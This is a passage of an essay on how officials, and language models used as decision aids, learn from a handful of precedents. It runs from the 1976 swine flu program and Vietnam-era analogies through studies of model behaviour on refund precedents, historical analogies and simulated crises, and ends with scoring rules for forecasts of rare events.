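Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, was one of the advisers who met on March 10. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people. According to a New York Times reporter who was there, Alexander asked at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had already discussed that option with his staff and ruled it out.

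In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg broadened his question to ask which evidence, arriving when, would change the plan, and to what. They preferred numerical odds where they could get them, but Sencer and other doctors thought it unprofessional to put a number on a guess. An expert who won't give a probability such as "10 percent" may still be willing to name evidence that would change the plan, such as a second outbreak.

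Asking the question would have made it obvious that Sencer's memorandum combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order within weeks, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate, since no vaccine would be ready until the summer at the earliest. Ford could have ordered the vaccine and announced that vaccinations would begin if there was a second outbreak of a certain size.

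Such a plan would also have told officials what to make of months without a case. Dowdle reports that a panel of 15 scientists, questioned in April and May, put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10 percent. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that a virus capable of causing a pandemic would show itself somewhere by September, after the southern winter. If no outbreak occurred, the probability should have fallen to

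(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 0.022,

or about 2 percent. Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, instead went on telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Both statements were as true in August as in March, so neither gave Ford a reason to reconsider.

American officials had come closer to this approach in 1957. When a new strain appeared in Asia that spring, Dowdle writes, they made their plans depend on whether deaths stayed low or the virus became more dangerous. In August the surgeon general recommended vaccination through people's own doctors. The vaccine still came too late for many, and two of the officials involved in 1976 had spent years working out how to respond faster. If the government relied too much on past experience in 1976, it was probably the experience of this delay. The most recent pandemic, in 1968, had been fairly mild, so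 an official who simply expected a repeat of it would have been calmer.

Sencer had a serious objection to waiting. Vaccinated people need about two weeks to become immune, his staff expected a campaign to take two or three months, and air travelers could carry the virus around the country in less time. Sabin, who had changed his mind by June, replied that local volunteers could train in advance and vaccinate a neighborhood in a day or two. Salk said it was better to store the doses in people than in warehouses. Neustadt and Fineberg found some of the staff's assumptions weak, including one that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. A state health commissioner told them he could have vaccinated his whole state in six weeks, though nobody had tried it.

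The minister with the payment company can separate her decisions in the same way. Her lawyers can draft a guarantee today that takes effect only if the central bank refuses to lend or customers withdraw more than 30 percent of balances in a day. If neither has happened after a week, she will have good reason to think the run is ending.

### The defense of the swine flu program

Sencer lost his job over the affair. Thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had managed the program at the CDC, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They say the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and compared the threat to the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. They blame a member of the health secretary's staff for raising 1918 in a memo to the White House.

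The documents support only part of this. Sencer's memorandum opens with a list of seven facts. The second is that the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which the memorandum says killed 450,000 people. The sixth mentions the 1968 pandemic, and the 1957 pandemic isn't on the list. The CDC had also mentioned 1918 at its press conference in February. But the memorandum never predicted that swine flu would be as deadly as the 1918 flu, and Dowdle says that nobody at the advisers' meeting did either. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the prediction of a million deaths to Mathews. Several officials above Sencer would have thought of 1918 without the memorandum. Cooper, for example, had heard terrible stories about it from his father, a doctor.

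Sencer and Millar mainly argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little. The program cost $137 million, and a pandemic could have cost vastly more. Rough arithmetic suggests they have a point. By the figures in Sencer's memorandum, the 1968 pandemic killed about 16,000 more Americans than influenza does in an average year. Suppose that vaccinating 200 million people in advance would prevent half of those deaths, that waiting for a second outbreak would halve the benefit, and that the vaccine kills one person in two million.

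| Chance of a pandemic like that of 1968 | Expected net lives saved by vaccinating at once | Expected net lives saved by waiting for a second outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1,500 | 780 |
| 10 percent | 700 | 390 |
| 2 percent | 60 | 78 |

On these assumptions, vaccinating at once was the better choice if the chance of a pandemic was more than about 2.4 percent. In March, most of the advisers privately put the chance higher than that. By September it may have been slightly lower, though the difference is too small to show which choice was better. The table also omits the harm to public trust and the people whom the vaccine would paralyze but not kill, who outnumber those it would kill by almost twenty to one.

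So a reasonable official could have favored mass vaccination even at low odds. It is much harder to defend committing to it in March, six months before anybody received a dose. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix deserves serious debate. Kilbourne, who had opposed storing the vaccine, later defended that position by noting that influenza usually fades in summer and returns in winter. That is a good reason to discount a quiet summer in America, but it applies much less to a quiet winter in the southern hemisphere.

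Swine flu is therefore a mixed case. Inferring an eleven-year cycle was overfitting, and the forecast of a million deaths didn't account for changes in medicine. Neustadt and Fineberg add that officials treated influenza like polio, even though influenza keeps changing and polio was a stable target whose vaccine gave lasting protection. But the decision to make a vaccine was sound, and officials reached it partly by remembering 1957 and 1968.

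### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

The officials of 1976 were clearly afraid of a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic, but in foreign policy it is often less clear whether leaders believe their analogies. Jeffrey Record, in a paper for the US Air Force's university, concentrated on Munich and Vietnam, perhaps the two analogies that have most influenced American decisions about war. Leaders cite Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, to argue for fighting early, and Vietnam to argue for staying out, so a president who has already decided whether to fight can usually find an analogy to support the decision.

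The most detailed study of the question is *Analogies at War* (1992), in which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines the 1965 decisions that took the United States into a full-scale war in Vietnam. He argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. An analogy helps them decide what kind of situation they are in, how much is at stake, which policies are likely to work and what could go wrong.

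Khong worked out which of President Lyndon Johnson's options each analogy favored and compared that with what Johnson chose. He then used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to check whether they had reasoned that way in private before the decision.

Johnson refused to withdraw, but he also turned down the most aggressive options and built up American forces gradually. Munich can explain only his refusal to withdraw, because it is equally consistent with any use of force. The Korean War also explains his restraint. American troops had saved South Korea after the invasion of 1950, which suggested that they could save South Vietnam. Their advance toward the Chinese border had also brought China into the war, which suggested that escalating too far was dangerous.

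George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, feared that the Americans would fail in Vietnam as the French had. Vietnamese forces had besieged and defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball also rejected the comparison with Korea, because South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. His colleagues replied that the United States was not France. They examined how their situation differed from the French case much more carefully than how it differed from Korea.

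Skeptics say the analogies were only justification. They argue that Johnson and his advisers were already determined not to lose a country to communism and would have fought in Vietnam even without the Korean War. Khong's best answer is that officials used the analogies in secret discussions, where they had no public to persuade, and that the Korean analogy explains details of the policy that general opposition to communism doesn't.

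This evidence is good but not decisive. Officials have to persuade each other, so even a private memorandum can be advocacy. Khong also knew what Johnson had chosen when he worked out what each analogy recommended, which makes it easier to find one that fits that choice. His evidence is strongest on the choice between ways of fighting, and weaker on whether Johnson would have fought at all.

If Khong is right, the Korean analogy was sound in some respects and overfitted in others. China, a large neighbor with a stake in the war, might well have intervened again. But the success of American troops in Korea depended on having an enemy army to push back across a line, and Johnson's advisers assumed that success would carry over to Vietnam.

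### Precedents that served governments well

The Great Depression is the usual example of a precedent that helped. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, and the money supply fell by about a third while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did little to stop it. Ben Bernanke had spent much of his academic career studying those years. As chairman of the Federal Reserve when the financial system began to collapse in 2008, he had it lend on an enormous scale. After a run on money market funds that September, the Treasury guaranteed their balances and the withdrawals slowed. American unemployment peaked at 10 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the Depression.

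The Depression was one crisis, but it gave economists many cases to compare. Dozens of countries went through it with different policies, and those that left the gold standard early tended to recover sooner. By 2008, economists had argued about its causes for more than seventy years. A finance minister with two runs on payment companies to learn from has much less evidence. Even so, the outcome in 2008 is imperfect evidence that knowing the history helped. The United States also had deposit insurance by then, which it lacked in 1930, and officials who knew about the Depression still let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail.

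The swine flu program soon became a useful precedent. In January 1977, another strain of influenza broke out in a Florida nursing home. The only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine, so the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the mixture. He brought in experts from outside the small circle of influenza specialists, had them deliberate in public, and released it for people at high risk without resuming the mass campaign.

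A new swine flu started spreading in April 2009. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *1976 Ft. Dix swine flu outbreak offers guidance* (2009) reported that the earlier episode was sure to influence the response, and that Sencer hoped his experience would help. Avoiding mass vaccination, the crude lesson of 1976, would have been a mistake, because this time there was a pandemic. Officials ordered a vaccine and announced that they would decide separately whether to use it, much as Alexander had wanted. They began using it in October. Sencer had been right to worry about time, because production was slow and the autumn wave peaked before most of the doses arrived.

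### Influenza plans and Covid-19

In a more recent case, Britain entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a plan for influenza. The plan was its only national pandemic strategy and dated from 2011, two years after the swine flu pandemic. It stated that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by a former judge, concluded in its first report in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the government all but abandoned the strategy as soon as it had to use it.

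It was reasonable to give influenza priority. It had caused every major respiratory pandemic of the previous hundred years, so a forecaster using base rates would also have ranked it first. But governments mistakenly treated features of influenza as features of pandemics in general. With influenza, one person typically infects the next within about three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. With the coronavirus, the interval was closer to five days, and countries that traced contacts early slowed its spread.

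South Korea's last crisis before Covid-19 was an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. A traveler brought it home in 2015, and it infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and get the data it needed to trace contacts. It used both powers within weeks of its first Covid-19 case. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from Covid-19, and Britain had recorded more than 70,000.

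South Korea, like Britain, prepared for a repeat of its own most recent scare. That scare was MERS, and South Korea was lucky that the next pandemic was also caused by a coronavirus. If a fast-moving influenza had arrived instead, contact tracers might have fallen behind within days, and historians might now be writing about a government that had learned too much from MERS. Britain's failure is more instructive because it didn't depend only on luck. British officials knew about SARS and MERS, and had held an exercise on MERS in 2016. With little extra effort, they could have written a plan that covered both influenza and coronaviruses.

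### Are the failures selected by hindsight?

Most well-known cases of overlearning came to light because something went wrong. Califano commissioned the swine flu study after the program had collapsed. If a deadly pandemic had arrived in the winter of 1976, Sencer would probably have been hailed as a hero for the same memorandum, and Alexander would have been criticized for wanting to keep the vaccine in storage.

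This kind of selection can easily make a practice that usually works look like one that usually fails. Suppose that governments relied on a recent precedent in 100 crises and that it misled them in 20. If historians write about 15 of those failures and 5 of the 80 successes, three quarters of the published cases will be failures, although the true rate is one in five. A decision aid that searches the published record for examples would find the higher rate. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

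Cases of learning too little are also easy to miss, because an official who ignores a precedent rarely mentions it. In 1960, the US surgeon general set out a framework for the next influenza pandemic, based on experience from the 1957 pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* reports that health officials still planned mainly after a new virus had appeared. Britain's neglect of SARS and MERS could also count as learning too little.

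A better test would start with a complete set of decisions and ignore how they turned out. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) came close to this in *The making of hawks and doves*. They studied every member since 1951 of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and asked whether the inflation members had lived through affected their decisions.

For each member at each meeting, the economists calculated the forecast the member would have made by learning only from inflation during his or her lifetime. The forecast moves toward each new inflation figure by a fraction θ/t of the gap between them, where t is the member's age. They set θ at about 3, based on earlier research into what households expect. In a simplified version of this rule, inflation before age a gets roughly (a/t)³ of a member's total weight. In 1985, a member aged 40 would have given about 43 percent of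 the weight to the high inflation of the 1970s, and a member aged 70 about 32 percent.

The members' calculated forecasts helped predict how they voted, how they talked about inflation in speeches and what they forecast themselves twice a year. If a member's calculated forecast was a tenth of a percentage point above those of colleagues at the same meeting, he or she was about a third more likely to dissent in favor of higher interest rates. Dissents are rare, so even then a dissent was unlikely. The average calculated forecast of the members present also helped explain the interest rate the committee chose, so the differences between members didn't fully cancel out.

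The strongest evidence that policymakers give some past events the wrong weight is that members of the rate-setting committee weighted past inflation differently depending on when they were born. Recent inflation may well deserve more weight than old inflation, but the right amount doesn't depend on a member's age. All the members had the same statistics and were setting rates for the same economy, so they can't all have been weighting the past correctly.

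Malmendier and colleagues showed that experience moved votes, but their study is weaker evidence that it made those votes worse. A committee of mixed ages may do better than one whose members all remember the same decade. They also studied the slow effect of a lifetime's inflation, whereas a finance minister in a panic may be thinking of a single week. That would be much harder to study in the same way, because finance ministers don't leave a regular record of votes on bank runs.

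## What do language models do with a few precedents today?

Language models are much easier to study than finance ministers because a researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times and change only the precedents shown with it. Nobody seems to have done this with runs on financial firms, and the closest experiment is about refunds.

### Past decisions and past facts

A company that uses a language model to decide refund requests can have it look up similar past cases first. Each past case includes the facts and the recorded decision. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied these separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

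They paraphrased nine real policies, including the game store Steam's refund rules and the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests that could go either way. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, approved in one, two or three of four tries. For each of these requests, they wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. Three of the near-copies deserved approval under the policy and three deserved denial. The model then decided the original request after seeing three of the near-copies as past cases. These were all marked "approve", all marked "deny", or all shown without a decision.

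In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier, because an update removed a mode that the store had advertised. The customer has played for three hours, and Steam guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play, so the decision is discretionary. When three past requests were shown as denied, DeepSeek never approved the new one in six tries. When the same three were shown as approved, it approved the new one all six times and cited "similar past cases" as a reason.

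The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55 percent of the time.

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44 percent | 74 percent |
| None shown | 33 percent | 59 percent |
| Deny | 6 percent | 29 percent |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 points on average. The same switch raised it by 33 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 31 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, though Haiku was tested on a different set of requests under invented policies.

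The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, and Luna 21 points less often. Three hours of play probably looks worse next to three customers who all played for less than two. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. The model may learn from the stronger cases what the current request lacks, or the stronger cases may simply raise its standard for approval.

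Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy, to test whether this push made the decisions more accurate. The push was about as large on requests they approved (25 points) as on those they denied (23 points), so it moved some decisions away from the right answer.

Surprisingly, the table shows that adding past cases that deserved approval, each with the correct decision, lowered the approval rate from 55 percent to 44 percent. A company that added good examples of approved refunds to its records could end up with a model that refuses more refunds.

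DeepSeek's highest and lowest approval rates have a fairly sensible explanation. It approved 74 percent of the time when the company had apparently approved weaker requests, and 6 percent of the time when the company had apparently refused stronger ones. A lawyer might argue the same way, but the argument works only if the recorded decisions are right, and in both conditions they contradicted the policy. In the Steam example, one of the past customers had a ban for cheating, which under the policy rules out a refund for that game, so the model should have treated that approval as a possible mistake.

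Letting DeepSeek reason before answering helped somewhat. On the invented policies, it cut the effect of the recorded decisions from 55 points to 38. It also made the model much stricter in general, which may account for part of the drop.

### Near-copies and looser matches

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points, with an uncertainty range that extended down to zero, compared with 43 points for near-copies of the request being decided.

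This is roughly how a sensible adviser would behave. If a company has already approved an almost identical request, it has largely decided this one, while its decision about a different complaint is much weaker evidence. Averaging past cases, weighted by similarity, follows the same principle. But the two sets of past cases also differed in their facts and in which rules applied, so similarity may not explain the whole gap.

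The effect was even smaller, about 4 points, on requests that were mostly not close calls for DeepSeek, again with past cases from a different request. Recorded decisions therefore seem to matter most when a request is a close call for the model and a past case closely matches it.

The effect of the facts shrank much less, from 29 points to 22, and that difference could be chance.

### How far does a refund resemble a financial crisis?

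A refund desk has a written policy and good reason to follow its own past decisions, because customers with the same claim deserve the same treatment. The finance minister has no such policy, and the guarantees given to the first two payment companies don't oblige her to give one to the third. The record of those decisions shows her only what earlier officials chose to do, not whether it was necessary. If recorded decisions influence an AI crisis adviser as they did DeepSeek, it will lean toward a guarantee partly because two other governments issued one.

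Real crises are rarely near-copies of each other, so the 9-point effect is probably a better guide to a crisis than the 42-point one. However, the model relies on somebody's description of the crisis. If the minister's staff summarize all three runs as "app, no deposit insurance, rumor of losses", the descriptions will be near-copies even if the runs were not. The summary would also omit the central bank's promise to lend to the third company, which matters more than any of the similarities.

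The effect of the facts could be the more serious problem in a crisis, because it hardly depended on how closely the precedent matched the new case. A model that has just read about two catastrophic runs might judge a serious one to be mild. Nobody has tested this, and a model advising on a crisis might behave quite differently from one applying a refund policy.

Wrong records can also mislead a model. On the invented policies, Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, which moved DeepSeek's answers about 18 points toward the errors. When the errors fell on the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40 points. They then had a model decide each past case again from its facts, and showed DeepSeek the new decisions instead of the stored ones. This removed most of the shift, but it missed the target they had set in advance on a stricter measure because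 the checking model also made mistakes. The remedy also needs a policy that settles what the right decision was, and no such policy can settle whether the first payment company needed its guarantee.

Every request in these experiments included either three past cases or none, and the model answered yes or no. The experiments therefore can't show whether one past case would have influenced the model less than three, or whether the model would have been less sure with fewer cases.

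### Forty-three people or ten thousand

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did vary the amount of evidence. They gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B, a report of an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version of the report, people disliked losses, and about 60 percent refused a toss that would win $6 or lose $5. In the other, people were keen to gamble, and 80 percent accepted the same toss. The report gave the number of people as either 43 or 10,583. They then asked each model which of the bets it would take itself.

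The models copied the people they had read about, and the number of people in the report made almost no difference. After the report of cautious people, GPT-4o's choices implied that it weighed losses 26 percent more heavily than gains when the sample was large and 22 percent more heavily when it was small. After the report of keen gamblers, the figure was 7 percent for both sample sizes. Qwen's choices implied that it weighed losses 74 percent more heavily after the cautious report, with either sample size, and weighed gains slightly more heavily than losses after the gamblers' report.

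Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behavior without any statistical reasoning. Their result is striking but calls for caution. They asked the models for their own choices, and the models were wrong to copy at all, because how strangers bet is a poor reason to accept or refuse a bet, whether there are 43 strangers or 10,583.

Also, 43 is not a very small sample. If 26 of 43 people refuse a bet, Laplace's rule gives a 60 percent chance that the next person refuses, the same as for the large sample. The larger sample should only make the forecaster more certain. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 45 to 74 percent with 43 people, and from about 59 to 61 percent with 10,583. The experiment didn't have the models report how certain they were. Comparing two people with two hundred would have been a much harder test, and much closer to the minister's position.

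In another of their experiments, the models read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and learned that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Twelve is more than 11, so the choice doesn't show that people like Tenits better. Both models still favored Tenits, about as strongly as when people had given up money to get them. They treated a choice as evidence of a preference when it had a simpler explanation. An adviser would make a similar mistake if it took two guarantees as proof that two runs needed them, when nervous ministers might have issued them anyway.

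Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave twelve models questions that psychologists had written to reveal biases in people, and asked each question 100 times. Three of the questions were about sample size. The classic question on this topic is whether a large hospital or a small one records more days on which over 60 percent of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all three questions right every time, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each always got one of them wrong.

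These questions have been in psychology textbooks for decades, so the models were very likely trained on the answers. A model could also correctly state that small samples vary more and still fail to apply this when a report mentions 43 people in passing. The two studies can't show whether one model does both, because they mostly tested different models.

Bini and colleagues also came close to testing whether models overweight the latest event. They showed six models a chart of 40 past values of a randomly changing quantity and asked for forecasts. The three larger models gave the latest value about the right weight when forecasting one step ahead, but too much when forecasting five steps ahead. The three smaller models gave it too much weight even at one step. Telling the larger models what kind of process had produced the numbers made their one-step forecasts worse.

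The models in these two studies date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A current model would almost certainly answer the hospital question correctly. We don't yet know whether it would also hedge more after two cases than after two hundred without being reminded to.

### Asking a model for a historical analogy

When an official asks a chatbot what others have done, as Ulf Kristersson did, the model chooses the precedents. In *Past Meets Present*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied how well models make that choice by giving a model the name and description of an event and asking for a similar event from history. Twenty of the events had a well-known match, such as Covid-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1918, and another 160 had none.

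To score the answers, they had GPT-4 summarize both events under four headings: topic, background, process and result. The score is

Σ w × A × max(0.35 − L, 0),

where the sum runs over the four headings. A is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 4, of how similar the two events are in their general idea, and L is the share of words that the two summaries have in common. The weights w are 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, and 2 each for process and result. A pair of events scores well if the underlying story is the same but the details differ, and the highest possible score is 7.7.

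This distinguishes structure from surface better than a search for similar wording would. When people from a university history department ranked four possible analogies for each famous event, the correlation between their rankings and the scores was 0.73. But Li and colleagues chose the weights and the 0.35 because they agreed best with those rankings, so the correlation probably overstates the agreement.

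The formula is also a poor fit for crisis advice because it gives double weight to the result, and the minister's run has no result yet. And a high score doesn't show that the shared features caused either outcome.

The models in the main tests were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and old by now. When simply asked for an analogy, they did well on the famous events and less well on the rest, which suggests they were often repeating comparisons they had read. Li and colleagues also worried about stereotyping, their term for the models' tendency to pick events that involved the same countries or people instead of the same underlying story.

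The researchers tried to fix this by having the model criticize its own suggestions. One copy of the model proposed five candidates, and a second copy either picked one or had the first try again. They used Wikipedia to check that each event was real. On the events without a famous match, this method raised the average score from 3.69 to 3.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 3.73 to 3.91 for Llama. The historians also preferred the results.

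The criticism itself probably explains only part of the gain, since the second copy requested new candidates only about one time in ten. Most of the gain apparently came from comparing several candidates side by side. A simpler method, in which the model summarized ten candidates under the four headings and chose between them, already scored 3.83 and 3.90. That fits the experiments in which people recalled poor matches but recognized good ones.

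The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo two descriptions of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The model compared the attack to the storming of the Bastille when the crowd was described as defending the Constitution, and to the Reichstag fire when it was described as attacking democracy. This is one of only a few examples they picked out, and in another the analogy stayed the same. Still, an official who describes a crisis in a way that favors one policy may well get back a precedent that favors it too, and could easily mistake that for independent support.

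### One precedent in a real war

In most tests on past crises, the model may have read how the crisis ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this problem by using the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments from the first days of the war and gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, only news from before each moment.

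The models had one obvious precedent, a 12-day war between the same countries in June 2025 that stayed fairly contained, with a restrained response from Iran. Right after the first strikes of 2026, the researchers asked the models whether a broader campaign would follow. Several models wrote that the earlier war was a bad guide. Claude described a "June 2025 Template" problem and wrote that Iran's leaders feared total war less because they had already survived one American attack. Gemini gave a similar argument. Within days the war had drawn in nine countries, so these models were right on this point.

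Li and colleagues describe this as overcoming historical bias. It does show that current models don't automatically predict a repeat of the last crisis, and the argument is good because it rests on a specific way the first war had changed the conditions for the second. But it is a single case, and the researchers chose which answers to quote. They never removed the 2025 war from the news articles or changed how it had ended, so nobody can tell how much it affected the forecasts. The argument may also have come from commentators in the articles, and a model that always predicts that this time will be different would have done just as well here.

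The same models relied on the past when asked at the same moment what Iran would attack. GPT-5.4 predicted measured strikes on military targets because Iran had "historically" favored them. Claude wrote that Iran had consistently tried not to provoke an overwhelming American response. This seems to conflict with its claim, in a separate answer, that Iran's leaders had lost their fear of total war. Both claims could be true, but neither question required Claude to reconcile them. An official who asked only one of the questions would have seen only one reading of Iran's record.

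### An opponent's record in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows what models do with a record they build up themselves, rather than with real history. In its simulations, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, they predicted the opponent's next move and then chose their own from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The precedents were the opponent's earlier moves.

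In games without a deadline, relying on that record worked fairly well. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents came to predict restraint and beat it every time. In games that ended on a fixed turn, relying on the record led to serious mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, often after threatening more than it did. On the last turn, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. A game rule that occasionally makes a move more extreme than the player chose then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

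In another game, Claude was comfortably ahead on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

Gemini's mistake was to treat 18 ordinary turns as precedents for the last turn, when a player who did nothing was certain to lose. After 18 restrained turns, Laplace's rule gives a 95 percent chance that the next will be restrained too, but that estimate applies only if the next turn is like the earlier ones.

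Payne finds that models often noticed the danger and then predicted restraint anyway. The simulation may be partly responsible, because it weighted recent moves heavily in the models' memory and let older ones fade, apart from major betrayals. People also often misjudge an opponent who has been patient for a long time. No people played these games, so we can't tell from them whether models are worse at this than people.

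### What nobody has measured yet

No published study appears to have given a model one, two, twenty and two hundred past crises and asked for a probability each time. If every past run needed a guarantee, Laplace's rule gives a probability that the next one will too of 0.75 after two runs and 0.95 after twenty. Nobody knows whether a current model's forecasts would differ that much, or at all, or whether it would give a wider range with fewer cases.

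Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether ten news reports about one run affect a model as much as reports on ten separate runs. This may be the most urgent gap for a decision aid that searches documents, because a search on a famous crisis will nearly always return many accounts of the same event. Nor has anyone changed the government's response in a crisis while keeping the outcome the same, to test whether a model confuses what officials did with what was necessary. The earlier test of prompts about base rates doesn't fill these gaps, since most of its questions had plenty of past cases.

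## How can calibration be tested on events that almost never happen?

A researcher could test within days whether a model's forecasts change when it is given two hundred past crises instead of two. Checking whether the forecasts are right is much harder, because a ministry could use a decision aid for ten years without seeing a single run on a payment company.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score for that forecast is

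(p − y)²,

and the logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both.

If a decision aid gives the minister's company a 75 percent chance of needing a guarantee, and the company needs one, the Brier score is 0.25², or 0.06, and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.75), or 0.29. If the company doesn't need one, the scores are 0.56 and 1.39.

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true probability. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a score modeled on betting, in which each forecast's winnings depend on the others' stakes. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that when three or more forecasts compete, a wrong forecast can have a better expected score than the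 true probability.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 20 of 1,000 small banks will have a run this year. A forecaster who gives every bank a 2 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Her colleague gives 8 percent to the 200 banks with low reserves, 16 of which have runs, and 0.5 percent to the other 800, 4 of which have runs. He is also perfectly calibrated, but an inspector can use only his forecasts to decide which banks to examine first.

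We can measure the difference by pairing each bank that had a run with each bank that didn't, and counting how often the forecaster gave the higher probability to the bank that had the run, with ties counting as half. She scores 50 percent, the same as guessing, and he scores 81 percent. He also does better on the scoring rules, where lower is better. His average Brier score is 0.0187 against her 0.0196, and his average logarithmic score is 0.081 against her 0.098.

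Language models can be well calibrated without being especially good forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 events from the prediction exchange Kalshi. All the models were better calibrated than the market's prices, but it was still hard to make money by using their forecasts to bet against the market.

### Fifty questions and no crisis

If a test has 50 independent questions about crises, each with a true chance of 2 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that no crisis occurs (0.98⁵⁰). If the true chance is 5 percent, there is still an 8 percent chance of no crisis. A test in which no crisis occurs is therefore weak evidence for choosing between an aid that forecasts 2 percent and one that forecasts 5 percent.

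When none of the forecast events happens, the aid that gave the lowest probabilities gets the best score under either rule. An aid that gives a probability of 0.1 percent when the true chance is 2 percent will beat an accurate one in more than a third of such tests.

Over enough questions the accurate aid should come out ahead, but the two rules differ greatly in how much.

| Stated probability, when the true chance is 2 percent | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
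|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0200 | 0.139 |

The overconfident forecast is only 2 percent worse on the Brier score but 42 percent worse on the logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is less than two percentage points, while the logarithmic score depends mostly on their ratio, which is 20 to 1. If one crisis occurs in 100 questions, the 0.1 percent forecast still gets a better Brier score but a clearly worse logarithmic score. Over 100 questions, the overconfident aid gets the better Brier score 40 percent of the time and the better logarithmic score 13 percent of the time.

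For this reason, Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, urged meteorologists to stop using the score. In his example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, yet a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25 percent. Serafini and colleagues would still use the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous, but would use the logarithmic score where it could lead to deaths.

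The logarithmic score looks like the better choice for a finance ministry, because treating a 2 percent risk as 0.1 percent could leave it without a plan. But a single forecast of zero for something that then happens makes the overall score infinitely bad, however good the other thousand forecasts were. The tester can forbid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, but the limits she sets will then affect the ranking.

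### Pooling different rare events

Testers can pool questions about many kinds of rare event, such as coups, bank runs and dam failures. If 1,000 independent events each have a 2 percent chance of happening, about 20 should occur. That is enough to reveal that an aid is underestimating the risk if it consistently gives a probability of 0.1 percent, which would imply only about one event.

Finer distinctions between forecasts take far more data. Serafini and colleagues worked through a test with 10,000 map cells. One forecast gave each cell a 0.1 percent chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. They would declare the higher forecast better only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, which would happen only about one time in five even if that forecast were exactly right.

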